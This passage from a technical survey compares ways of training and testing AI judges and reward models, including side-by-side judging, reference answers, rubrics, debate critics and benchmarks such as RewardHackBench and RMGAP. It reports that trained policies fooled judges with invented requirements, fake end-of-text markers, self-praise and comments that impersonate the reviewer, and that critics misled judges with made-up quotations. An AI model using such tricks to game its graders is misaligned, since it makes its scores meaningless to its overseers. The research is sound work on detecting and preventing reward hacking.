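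The pairwise loss is more like a pointwise loss than it looks. The average squared difference between two random draws is twice their variance, so a program can avoid going through all the pairs by subtracting each prompt's average error from the individual errors and squaring the results. GRPO similarly subtracts a prompt's average reward from each answer's reward.

These results concern squared errors on numerical grades, a setting Lee and colleagues chose partly for simplicity. The results help in deciding how to train a reward model that scores single answers, but they don't show whether a judge does better when it sees two answers side by side.

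### Results on fixed answers

Researchers first tested that question on answers that did not come from a policy trained to exploit the judge. In the 2024 paper *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong and colleagues found that AI judges' preference for long and authoritative answers affected their judgments more when they compared two answers than when they graded each one alone. The researchers proposed having the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing them, which improved results on LLMBar's adversarial items.

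The judges in that paper are now old, and the effect was not universal even then. In the original LLMBar tests, GPT-4 had done about equally well in both formats.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi and colleagues used language models to give answers features that appeal to a judge without improving quality. This manipulation flipped side-by-side verdicts in about 35% of cases, compared with about 9% for separate scores. Coarse scoring may explain some of the gap. If a judge gives whole-number grades and one answer leads by two points, making the other slightly more appealing may not change either grade, but it could flip a forced choice. Coarse grades also hide small improvements, and a developer who adds finer grades for training loses some of the protection against manipulation.

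Other evidence favours comparing answers side by side. Raina and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding short phrases to an answer could inflate its score when AI judges scored answers one at a time, and that judges comparing answers were harder to manipulate this way.

These findings can all be true because the tests manipulated answers in different ways. Extra polish makes an answer look better beside a plainer one, while a phrase that makes a judge give high marks has a less obvious effect when the judge chooses between two texts. Neither test shows which weakness a policy would find if it could try thousands of answers against the same judge.

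### Results from training

Liu and colleagues repeated their main experiment with judges that compare two answers. They built the judges on Qwen3-8B and trained them on the gold judge's choices. On test pairs, a judge that answered directly agreed with the gold judge 90.0% of the time, and one that reasoned first agreed 94.8% of the time. They then used each judge to train a policy, starting from Llama-3.1-8B.

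The pattern was the same as with single-answer scoring. The direct judge produced severe reward hacking. The reasoning judge produced a policy that again earned high ratings from the gold judge by writing text that deceives judges. Besides the invented requirements mentioned earlier, its answers contained many false end-of-text markers and repeated claims about their own quality.

On the public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers, this policy did even better than the one trained with a single-answer judge.

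| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama policy, single-answer reasoning judge (4B) | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Llama policy, side-by-side reasoning judge (8B) | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |

An 8-billion-parameter model had apparently matched o3, one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models at the time of the benchmark. The difference on hard prompts suggests that the policy had learned a trick that works when answers are compared. The benchmark also compares answers, so invented requirements could count against the rival there too. On the hard prompts, GPT-4.1 must write its own answer before judging the two it is given, but the result shows that this step isn't enough to stop the trick from working. The two training judges also differed in size, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

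Training with a side-by-side judge took about six times as long, so the team didn't run larger experiments. The extra computing did not protect against reward hacking in this case.

Comparing answers side by side had a worse result in a secondary experiment by researchers at Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) mainly study whether a critic can help a judge, but they also showed the judge two solutions instead of one. The policy was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. The tasks were competition-style maths problems with known results, which the researchers used to check the judge but not to train the policy.

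In the standard set-up, the judge read one solution and voted several times on whether its final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour. In the variant, the judge read two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one, which received a reward of 1 while the other received 0. The team hoped the judge would be harder to fool when it could compare an incorrect solution with a correct one. Instead, the policy hacked the judge faster than it did with single solutions.

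Kenton and colleagues explain that comparing answers trained the policy more efficiently towards what the judge liked, but didn't help the judge recognize correct solutions. They call the test preliminary. They trained and evaluated on the full set of problems, holding none back, and didn't study the resulting solutions in detail. They did match the total number of judgements in the two set-ups, so the test was fair in that respect.

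The results in favour of comparison come from Aggarwal and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots, and used an untrained copy of the same model as the judge. For each prompt the policy wrote eight answers. The team tried four ways of scoring them:

- grading each answer alone
- comparing one randomly chosen answer with each of the other seven
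- comparing all 28 pairs
- scoring all 56 groups of three

The table shows how often the trained policies beat the reference answers on two public benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4o as its judge, and ArenaHard 2.0 uses GPT-4.1. The first column of results is corrected for length.

| Scoring method | AlpacaEval, length corrected | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing |
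|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.5 | 39.2 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| One at a time | 40.1 | 46.2 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Pairs with one shared answer | 41.0 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 43.9 | 49.2 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Groups of three | 42.0 | 48.1 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

Comparing answers side by side helped most on the hard prompts, where scoring them one at a time did not improve on the original model. On creative writing, all four methods roughly doubled the win rate, and the differences between them were within the margins of error.

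The gap between the uncorrected and length-corrected AlpacaEval results gives a rough idea of how much each policy gained from writing longer answers. The gap was 6.1 points with grading one at a time and 5.3 with comparing all pairs. These results show no sign that comparison made the policy depend more on length, although the studies of fixed answers might lead one to expect that it would.

### Why the results differ

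The tasks explain part of the disagreement. A final answer to a maths problem is either right or wrong, so many pairs of answers tie on correctness. If a policy solves 65% of its problems and two attempts succeed or fail independently, both are right or both are wrong in 54.5% of pairs. The judge must still choose, so its choice depends on something else, such as tone or layout, and the winner gets the full reward. If the policy improves to 75%, the share of tied pairs rises to 62.5%. The true shares are probably higher, because two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

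An accurate judge that graded the solutions separately would give tied solutions the same reward. This may be why comparison led to faster hacking in Kenton's experiment. Two answers to an open-ended request are rarely tied in this sense, so a comparison is more likely to find a real difference. Aggarwal's team graded maths solutions one at a time and compared answers to chat prompts. In those comparisons, the judge scored each answer from 0 to 10 and could give both the same score, so it didn't have to pick a winner.

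Aggarwal's experiment changed the amount of judging as well as the format. An answer graded alone received one grade, while an answer in the all-pairs method was judged 14 times, against seven other answers in both orders. If the judge's random errors were independent, averaging 14 scores would make the error about 3.7 times smaller. A small model's grades are probably noisy, so this alone could account for much of the improvement. Grading each answer alone 14 times would test this explanation, but the published comparison doesn't include that test. More judging can't remove a preference that the judge shows every time, which fits what happened to Liu's side-by-side judge.

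The experiments also measured success differently. Kenton's team could check each solution against a known result. Aggarwal's team relied on AI judges that compare answers, so a policy trained by comparison may have learned to write answers that such judges pick. GPT-4.1, which judged the answers to their hard prompts, also scored Liu's deceptive policy at 86.2. Win rates of 5% to 10% make it unlikely that Aggarwal's policies had found a trick of that kind, but they don't rule out milder ones.

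## Giving the judge a reference answer, a checklist or a critic

Developers can help a judge find errors while it still grades one answer at a time. They can give it a correct answer for comparison, break the task into a checklist, or train another model to point out faults.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

A reference answer lets a judge catch errors it would otherwise miss. If the input gives 1869 as the year the Suez Canal opened, the judge only has to compare that date with the one in the answer to mark down a confident "1879". The comparison also exposes most off-topic answers, because they won't contain the right result. It is less useful for catching answers that disobey the prompt. A three-paragraph explanation of why leaves turn yellow can match a two-sentence reference on every fact, so the judge must still check the length against the prompt. If the judge compares only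 results, it will also pass a solution that reaches the right result through faulty working.

A correct answer may look different from the reference. Aggarwal and colleagues found this with maths and physics problems whose answers are equations, sets or matrices. For example, math-verify, a program that compares formulas by fixed rules, failed to match "−4in" with a reference that put the n before the i and set the i in upright type. The team collected 168 cases in which math-verify and the language model o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched its reference. Human reviewers agreed with o3 in 94% of the cases and with math-verify in 6%. The sample included only disagreements, so these figures don't show how often either one errs on ordinary answers.

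Such mistakes penalize a policy for correct work. Aggarwal's team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 249,000 problems of this kind and measured its average score on maths and science benchmarks. The score rose from 13.3 to 16.3 when math-verify supplied the rewards, and to 31.8 when gpt-oss-120b compared the answers with the references. On another dataset, where many answers were plain numbers, the score reached 28.7 with math-verify and 30.5 with gpt-oss-120b. On the harder problems, rewards from a small model that other researchers had trained specifically to compare answers lowered the score to 9.5, even though that model had agreed with people on 83% of the 168 disputed cases.

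Those 249,000 problems started without known answers because a language model wrote them. The team sampled eight solutions to each problem from gpt-oss-120b and kept an answer as the reference if at least five solutions agreed on it. This vote removes occasional mistakes, but if the model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, that mistake becomes the reference and the judge marks correct answers wrong. Open-ended requests are harder still because they have many good answers. If the reference gives one good method for the wine stain, a judge might mark down another that works just as well.

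### Training with and without references

In a separate experiment, Aggarwal's team trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 maths problems whose answers are hard for a program to check. Only some of the judges received the reference answers. The table shows the policy's average accuracy in five maths competitions and on a set of physics problems.

| Judge | Maths, no references | Maths, with references | Physics, no references | Physics, with references |
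|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 38.8 | 40.7 | 17.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 41.9 | 41.2 | 16.5 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, trained as a judge | 43.4 | 43.2 | 18.8 | 19.4 |

Before this training, the policy scored 35.2 in maths and 15.6 in physics. Reference answers made the 32-billion-parameter judge 16% more accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and made the version trained as a judge 10% more accurate. But the policies trained with and without reference answers did about equally well in maths.

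One possible reason is that the large judge could already solve many of the problems, so the references added little. Its remaining errors may also have been too irregular for a small policy to exploit. Only the policy trained with the smallest judge, which could solve fewer problems, did better in maths with references. But that policy did slightly worse in physics, and the comparison has no margins of error, so this is weak evidence. Training also lasted at most 1,000 steps, and a longer run would give a policy more chances to find the judge's mistakes.

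With reference answers, math-verify raised the maths average only to 35.7, while every judge raised it further without them. For answers that can take many forms, how well the grader compared them mattered more than whether it had a reference.

### Turning a checklist into a score

A reference mostly helps a judge check the final result. A rubric can also cover the steps, the details and the instructions in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Huawei developed for questions about images. Several large models each propose criteria for a question, and a model merges the proposals, keeping the criteria that most of them include. If a trusted answer exists, it must satisfy every essential criterion, because a criterion that a correct answer fails is itself a mistake.

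Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3 and is either essential or additional. Here is an invented rubric for the wool carpet question, applied to the answer that recommended blotting the stain, dabbing it with bleach and rinsing.

| Criterion | Type | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to remove the stain | Essential | 3 | 1 |
| Recommends nothing that damages wool | Essential | 3 | 0 |
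| Says to blot the stain | Additional | 1 | 1 |
| Says to rinse afterwards | Additional | 1 | 1 |

The bleach answer's weighted sum is 5 out of 8, even though its advice ruins the carpet. A plain sum has the same weakness as a reward head, because good features make up for a serious fault. Yu's team therefore sets the whole score to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them, so the bleach answer gets 0. But the same answer would have received full marks if the rubric's writer had forgotten about damage to wool.

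The method also stretches the scores within each group of answers before adding them up, because some checks give nearly every answer a high score. For example, when a program compares transcriptions with the original text, one with a single mistake and one with ten may both score above 0.9. If every answer in the group is above a threshold, the method spreads their scores between 0.5 and 1, so 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.5, 0.78 and 1. If every answer is below the threshold, the scores stay between 0 and 0.5, so the best of several failures doesn't get full credit.

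Stretching makes real differences easier to learn from, but combined with the rule about essential criteria, it can leave a high-scoring answer with no reward. This can happen to an answer that scores 0.95 on two essential criteria if others in its group score 0.99, because after stretching, both criteria count as only partly met.

### Answers that meet the wording but not the substance

A model still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion, and it can be too generous. In one of Yu's examples, the question is which component in a diagram of a coal-fired power station uses coal and water to make steam. The correct answer is the boiler. A long, fluent response described combustion, mentioned "the main heat exchange vessel of the system" and added that the exact label depends on the diagram. A judge gave it full credit because the description fitted a boiler.

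Another question shows a price list and asks which book is cheapest. The response copies the prices into a page of pointless integrals and concludes that the cheapest book is the one "encoded by the minimal eigenvalue of the price matrix". The judge gave this full credit too because the response had listed the right book at the lowest price, even though it never named a book as its answer.

Yu's team reduces such errors by using a program to score any criterion that has a definite value, such as a date, a number or an option letter. A language model only extracts the value from the answer, and the program compares it with the target. In both examples the model found no stated choice to extract, so the program gave 0. The team withholds the target from the model, which might otherwise copy it instead of reading the answer. It also withholds the image, because the model might solve the problem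 itself and report its own solution as the answer's. For criteria that need interpretation, the same model judges the answer against a written reference and gives 0, 0.5 or 1.

To test these precautions, the team made 1,000 abnormal answers, 250 of each of four kinds. Some never gave a final answer, some were fluent but off topic, and some were plausible but wrong. The rest were adversarial, using tricks that an automated search had found to work on the grader, including the two above. The table shows, in percent, the grader's accuracy on ordinary answers and how often it gave undeserved credit to each kind of abnormal answer.

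| Set-up | Accuracy on ordinary answers | No final answer | Off topic | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Grader also sees the image | 94.9 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| No limits on what the grader sees | 94.6 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No program to compare values | 95.3 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

Off-topic answers almost never succeeded, which makes sense when the checklist lists specific facts an answer must contain. The precautions helped most against evasive and adversarial answers. Testing only ordinary answers would not have shown this benefit, because the version without the program was the most accurate on them.

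Even with these precautions, the full method gave adversarial answers undeserved credit on 21.4% of the criteria that used the program and 13.7% of those that the judge graded. The program compares values reliably, but it depends on the model to extract them. Some adversarial answers reason correctly and then choose the wrong option, so the model may extract the right value from the reasoning instead of the wrong one from the conclusion.

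Yu and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that accepts images for the training experiment. Before training, it averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks. The table compares training on full rubrics with training on a check of the final answer alone.

| Training data | Final answer only | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The rubrics added between 0.8 and 1.7 points. The team used these same benchmarks to choose the best of ten saved versions of each policy, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high, although both methods were treated the same way. The team tested the weakened graders only on the fixed set of abnormal answers, so we don't know how much each precaution matters when a policy is trained against the grader. Liu's experiment is a reason for caution, since policies still hacked a 14-billion-parameter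 judge that had a checklist for every prompt.

### A critic with the opposite reward

Developers have to write a reference or checklist without knowing what tricks a policy will discover, whereas a critic can respond to each answer. The idea of using a critic comes from a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei to train AI systems through debate. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) explain in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* that a person who can't judge an answer directly may still be able to judge a debate about it, if the debaters narrow the dispute to claims simple enough to check.

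Kenton and colleagues tested this in the main experiment of their August 2026 paper, using the same Gemini policy, fixed judge and maths problems as in their test of side-by-side scoring. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was grading a stronger one for most of training.

They compared ordinary single-answer scoring with a debate version, in which the judge also read a critic's objection to the solution. The same model played both roles with different instructions, and training improved it at both. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. With six of the eight votes in favour, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

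Since the rewards always add up to 1, the critic gains whatever the solver loses. The critic can therefore earn more by exposing a solution that fools the judge, but also by persuading the judge to reject a correct one. In one version of the instructions, the critic was asked to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because agreeing with the solver lowers the critic's reward.

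### Measuring whether the judge is being fooled

A rising reward could mean that the solutions have improved or that the judge has become easier to fool. To tell these apart, Kenton's team used the known answers to measure how closely the judge's verdicts followed the truth, expressed as the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects. The score is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts are random. The team defined reward hacking as a fall in this score during training.

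Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. At first the judge accepts 65 of these and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.63. Later it accepts 69 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones. The approval rate has risen from 75% to 94%, although the number of correct solutions is the same, and the MCC has fallen to 0.29. The judge's accuracy has fallen much less, from 85% to 74%, because most solutions are correct and it accepts nearly everything.

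The MCC also depends on how many solutions are correct. If the judge kept its original error rates but 90 of the 100 solutions were correct, the MCC would be 0.53 instead of 0.63. A small fall during training therefore doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting the judge.

### What the critic changed

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily, and accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. A third policy, rewarded according to the known answers, showed roughly how high accuracy could get.

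| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Using known answers gave accuracy 4.67 points higher, before rounding, than using the judge alone. Adding the critic gained 2.11 of those points, which is the 45% recovery reported in the paper for debate. Avoiding the later decline matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop there.

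Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The comments resemble the imitation reviewer's notes in Liu's experiment, although the models and tasks were different. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, solutions from late in training had no such comments, but they still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

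The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the debate version used a learning rate four times lower to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning could delay hacking, so a judge-only run at that lower rate would be a fairer comparison. The table also combines four runs with a critic, three without one and one with known answers. The 45% depends on the single run with known answers, so it is less certain than the stable accuracy.

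The critic helped only when it learned alongside the solver. In early tests, adding a critic that stayed fixed during training gave no better results than using the judge alone. The team also trained the critic separately with known answers. It learned to recognize wrong solutions fairly well, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. The judge may have been too inconsistent, or its judgments too hard to change, for a better critic to help much.

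### Critics that mislead the judge

In early experiments with no limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe longer text. The team then limited objections to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalized the critic for exceeding the limit. This stopped the critic from winning through length, but a short objection may not be long enough to explain a subtle error. Kenton's team thinks that without such limits a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge.

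Wells and colleagues got a less encouraging result with a similar design. According to Kenton, their solver became more accurate, but the critic misled the judge with false objections and hacking got worse during training. Wells's team used Qwen3-30B-A3B and the MATH set of maths problems, most of which the model could already solve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, to make the problems harder.

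When problems are easy, a critic has few real errors to find. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that objects only to the wrong ones can win at most 5% of the time, and any further reward has to come from misleading the judge. In Kenton's experiment, a quarter to a third of the solutions were wrong, so a critic could earn much more reward by finding real errors. Kenton's team also used more capable models and updated all of the policy's weights, so we can't tell from the two experiments which difference mattered most.

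When Kenton's team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the results were close to what Wells found. The critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the solver reply to the objection made the weakened judge more reliable, and its accuracy nearly matched that of the standard judge with a critic. A reply made no difference with the standard judge. *When does debate help a weak judge* also reports no benefit from replies in tests where the critic could choose to agree with the solution.

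Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, tested critics in a simpler setting, on 10 programming problems. They sampled up to 20 solutions and kept the one that did best with the judge. With the judge alone, more sampling produced solutions that won more often but were less accurate. With a critic, accuracy no longer fell, although its small gains weren't statistically significant.

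Wells's solver could improve even though the critic was fooling the judge, because training depends on how solutions score relative to each other. Suppose false objections leave correct solutions with only 40% of the votes, while wrong ones get 20%. The judge would reject most correct solutions, but GRPO would still push the solver towards them. The scores stop favouring correct solutions when false objections work as well against them as real objections do against wrong solutions.

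## Testing a reward model before training with it

Developers can look for a reward model's errors before training a policy on its scores. Checking whether the model agrees with preference labels on ordinary answers reveals few of these errors. It is more useful to change an answer or prompt deliberately and check whether the score responds as it should. Testers can make a good answer worse, alter wording that shouldn't matter, or rewrite the prompt so that a different answer is correct. They can also use a program to search for errors that nobody has thought to test for.

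### A good answer and a spoiled copy

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called RewardHackBench, along with a method for correcting reward models. The test has 1,203 pairs, each with one good answer and one bad, covering 13 kinds of error. A reward model scores the two answers separately and passes only if the good one scores higher, so a tie counts as a failure.

The team itself made 784 of the pairs, which cover law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys admitted in New York drafted or revised the questions and good answers, starting from text written by language models and items from existing legal tests. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer with one error added but the same length and structure, and three American law students reviewed the pairs. The bad answers are on average about 1% longer than the good ones, so a reward model's preference for length can't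 determine its choice in many of these pairs.

The other 419 pairs in RewardHackBench are LLMBar, an older test of whether judges notice disobedient answers, with new labels. LLMBar's Neighbor and GPTInst sets became the off-topic items, and GPTOut, Natural and Manual became the items on style over substance. The labels don't fit perfectly. For example, the wrong answer to the Manual question about Catalonia is off-topic but is labeled as style. The LLMBar pairs also aren't matched in length, and the right answer to the Neighbor question about the cube is just "96".

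The team kept 236 legal pairs for its correction method and tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on the other 967 pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the worst and best models preferred the good answer.

| What the bad answer does | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Cites made-up cases | 33.9 | 98.4 |
| Pads the text with legal jargon | 60.9 | 87.0 |
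| Adds citations that don't support it | 46.3 | 95.5 |
| Leaves out part of a legal test | 45.7 | 78.6 |
| Puts the burden of proof on the wrong party | 87.1 | 100.0 |
| Bends the reasoning towards what the user wants | 51.4 | 98.6 |
| Replaces the advice with disclaimers | 64.3 | 98.6 |
| Removes appropriate caveats | 21.4 | 77.1 |
| Answers a related question (Neighbor) | 44.8 | 90.3 |
| Follows an altered instruction (GPTInst) | 43.5 | 95.7 |
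| Looks right but doesn't help (GPTOut) | 61.7 | 80.9 |
| Has a flaw found in real data (Natural) | 88.0 | 95.0 |
| Distracts by design (Manual) | 43.5 | 87.0 |

Each legal row rests on 60 to 70 pairs, so a single figure could be off by about 12 points either way.

The models gave the good answer the higher score in 67.5% to 84.1% of all pairs. Larger models did not always do better, since a Skywork model with 3 billion parameters reached 82.8% and an InternLM2 model with 20 billion reached 79.9%. GRM-Llama-3.2 and RM-Mistral had similar averages (74.2% and 71.0%), but on the Neighbor pairs GRM scored the on-topic answer higher 85.8% of the time and RM-Mistral only 44.8%. A developer worried about answers like the essay on carpet-making would need the figures for each type of pair to choose between these two models.

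GRM is weak on caveats. The bad answers in that row drop words such as "likely" and "generally" and present an uncertain legal conclusion as settled. GRM scored the careful version higher in 15 of 70 pairs. Fein and colleagues had already found that reward models penalize hedges, but their hedge was a stock phrase at the start of an answer. Here the caveats are part of what makes the answer correct, so penalizing them means scoring a misstatement of the law higher.

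In the faulty reasoning tests, all eight models did well when the bad answer put the burden of proof on the wrong party, but much worse when it left out part of a legal test. This fits the earlier point that an omission is hard to see in a single answer.

High scores on made-up legal cases are harder to interpret. A reward model can't look up a case, yet the large InternLM2 model scored the good answer higher in 98.4% of these pairs. It may penalize all citations. In the published example, the good answer cites nothing and the bad one adds fabricated or unsupported authorities, so that penalty would be enough to get the pair right. Pairing good answers that cite real cases with bad ones that cite invented cases would rule out this explanation.

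In that example, the tenant asks which procedural steps to take, and only the good answer mentions filing a response on time and attending hearings. A reward model could prefer the good answer for that reason alone, without reacting to the citations.

### Rewording that shouldn't matter

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models by altering the prompts and answers of RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change the result. One item asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The good answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the bad one names three animals (sharks, whales and dolphins).

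Some of the changes follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases by a language model, and five rounds of translation into Spanish and back. The rest target particular subjects. For example, one adds the comment "bad" after every line of correct code and "good" after every line of faulty code.

An answer wrapped in quotation marks arguably deserves a slightly lower score, so the team compared rankings instead of raw scores. If both answers get the quotation marks, both should lose about the same amount. Write x′ and y′ for the altered texts, y_w for the better answer and y_l for the worse one. A reward model that originally gets

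r(x, y_w) > r(x, y_l)

should then still get

r(x′, y_w′) > r(x′, y_l′).

The team tested ten leading reward models, seven that output a score and three that give their verdict as text. Large and small models of both types lost accuracy, and some changes to the test reduced accuracy to below 50%. The scoring model that did best on the original test was no longer the best under 18 of the 28 changes.

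The maths items in RewardBench show how a fixed test can overstate a reward model's ability. The correct solution always presented its result in a box and the wrong one always put it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model could pass by using only the layout. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. A model that used only the layout would have failed nearly every swapped pair, so this one was also using the content, but less than its original score suggested.

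The team also trained its own reward model in the ordinary way, on conversations. The table shows its accuracy in percent, averaged over the changes that apply to each part of the test.

| Part of RewardBench | Original | After the changes | Points lost to paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 5.0 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 4.9 |

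Paraphrasing did less damage than the stranger changes, except on safety. A developer whose policy writes clean text might care most about the last column, though a policy can start producing strange text during training if that text scores well.

Some failures here are not the reward model's fault, because some of the changes can alter the meaning. One deletes a random word from the prompt and another from the answer. If the word "two" disappears from the question about ocean animals, the longer list is not wrong. The team required the altered text to score as similar to the original on an automatic measure, but deleting one short word may barely change that score.

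A reward model can also pass some of these tests simply by ignoring the prompt. One of the changes encodes only the prompt, by shifting every letter 13 places in the alphabet, so a model that ignored the prompt would give exactly the same scores as before. Stable scores are a good sign only if the scores also change when the prompt changes in a way that should affect them.

### Prompts that make a different answer right

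*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model prefers the answer that suits the prompt. Each of its 1,097 items combines four answers to one question with four prompts, and each prompt makes a different answer the right one. In an item about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal answer suits a prompt that asks for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy answer suits a prompt about explaining the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.

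The researchers described style by formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, with five levels of each. Any two answers to a question had to differ by at least eight of a possible 20 levels in total. Seven language models wrote the answers. For each item, one of the models read all four answers and wrote a prompt to suit each of them. The researchers added two rewordings of every prompt to check whether the ranking stayed the same.

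Contrast Instructions had already used similar prompts to check whether scores depend on the question. RMGAP's design adds an exact baseline for a reward model that ignores the prompt. Each answer is right under one of four prompts and wrong under the other three, so such a model would always pick the same answer and be right exactly a quarter of the time, whatever style it scored highest. Comparing two answers at a time, it would be right exactly half the time.

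The table shows the best reward model and two large AI judges, each of which scored the answers in two ways. The last column gives the share of cases in which all three wordings of a prompt led to the same ranking of the four answers.

| Model and method | Pairs correct | Best of four correct | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B, reward head | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, ranks all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
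| Qwen3 235B, grades one at a time | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks all four | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, grades one at a time | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

The Skywork model uses the prompt but still chose the wrong answer about half the time. The two AI judges were more accurate when given all four answers together. But their full rankings changed with small differences in wording, partly because four answers can be ranked in 24 ways.

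Coarse grades may explain much of the gap between the two methods. When a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B, graded answers one at a time, it got 43.8% of pairs right and picked the best of four 20.0% of the time. Both figures are below what a judge that ignored the prompt would get. Ties are the likely reason, because AI judges often give several answers the same grade and Zhou and Li count a tie as a failure. The same model got 66.8% of pairs right when its score came from the probability it gave to particular words, which rarely produces a tie. It still scored each answer without seeing the others, so the improvement did not come from comparing answers.

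RMGAP tests a subtler skill than spotting off-topic answers. All four answers address the question, and the researchers checked the maths and code for correctness, so the reward model only has to judge which style fits the prompt. A reward model could do badly on this test and still reject off-topic answers. Some of the errors may also come from ambiguous items, since language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and people inspected only a fifth of the items.

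### Searching for errors nobody has listed

These tests all check for faults that their designers had in mind. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) instead had language models propose faults to look for in the same Llama-based Skywork reward model that Fein and colleagues tested.

The method depends on counterfactual pairs, which are two answers to one prompt that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. Call the feature A. The reward model's bias towards A is the average difference in score:

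R(A) = average of [r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A)].

A separate AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the same two answers side by side. Its bias is a win rate:

J(A) = share of comparisons won by the answer with A, with a tie counting as half.

The search looks for features with R(A) above 0 and J(A) below 0.5, meaning that adding the feature raises the reward model's score on average, but the judge prefers the altered answer less than half the time. Suppose adding a feature to four answers changes their scores by 1.0, 0.5, −0.2 and 0.7, and the judge prefers the altered version of only one answer. Then R(A) is 0.5 and J(A) is 0.25, so the feature counts as a bias.

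The researchers searched 20 topics separately, because a reward model can reward a feature in one setting and not in another. For example, turning an answer into a list raised its score by 2.30 on average when the user wanted a how-to guide, but by 0.02 over a broad mix of prompts. The search had five steps for each topic.

1. Proposal. Six open models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. A language model then read the scored answers and proposed features that the high-scoring ones had in common. It saw the scores upside down, so that it would look for features of bad answers. The researchers kept 64 proposals that differed in meaning.
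2. Testing. GPT-5-mini rewrote answers to add each feature and change as little else as possible. The reward model scored both versions, and the judge compared them.
3. Selection. The program dropped the weakest candidates and favoured those that no other candidate beat on both measures.
4. Mutation. A language model wrote four variations on each survivor, and the program tested these in the next round. After five rounds it had tried about 320 features.
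5. Validation. Models from three companies rewrote answers to new prompts, and the program kept features whose effects were statistically significant. The researchers then removed duplicates and features that people wouldn't object to.

Seventeen candidates remained, from seven of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 passed a stricter test on both measures. This test required the effect to appear with at least two of the three rewriting models. The table shows five of those ten and one that failed. The scores and win rates are averages over the three rewriting models, and the last column shows how often the feature appeared in the original answers.

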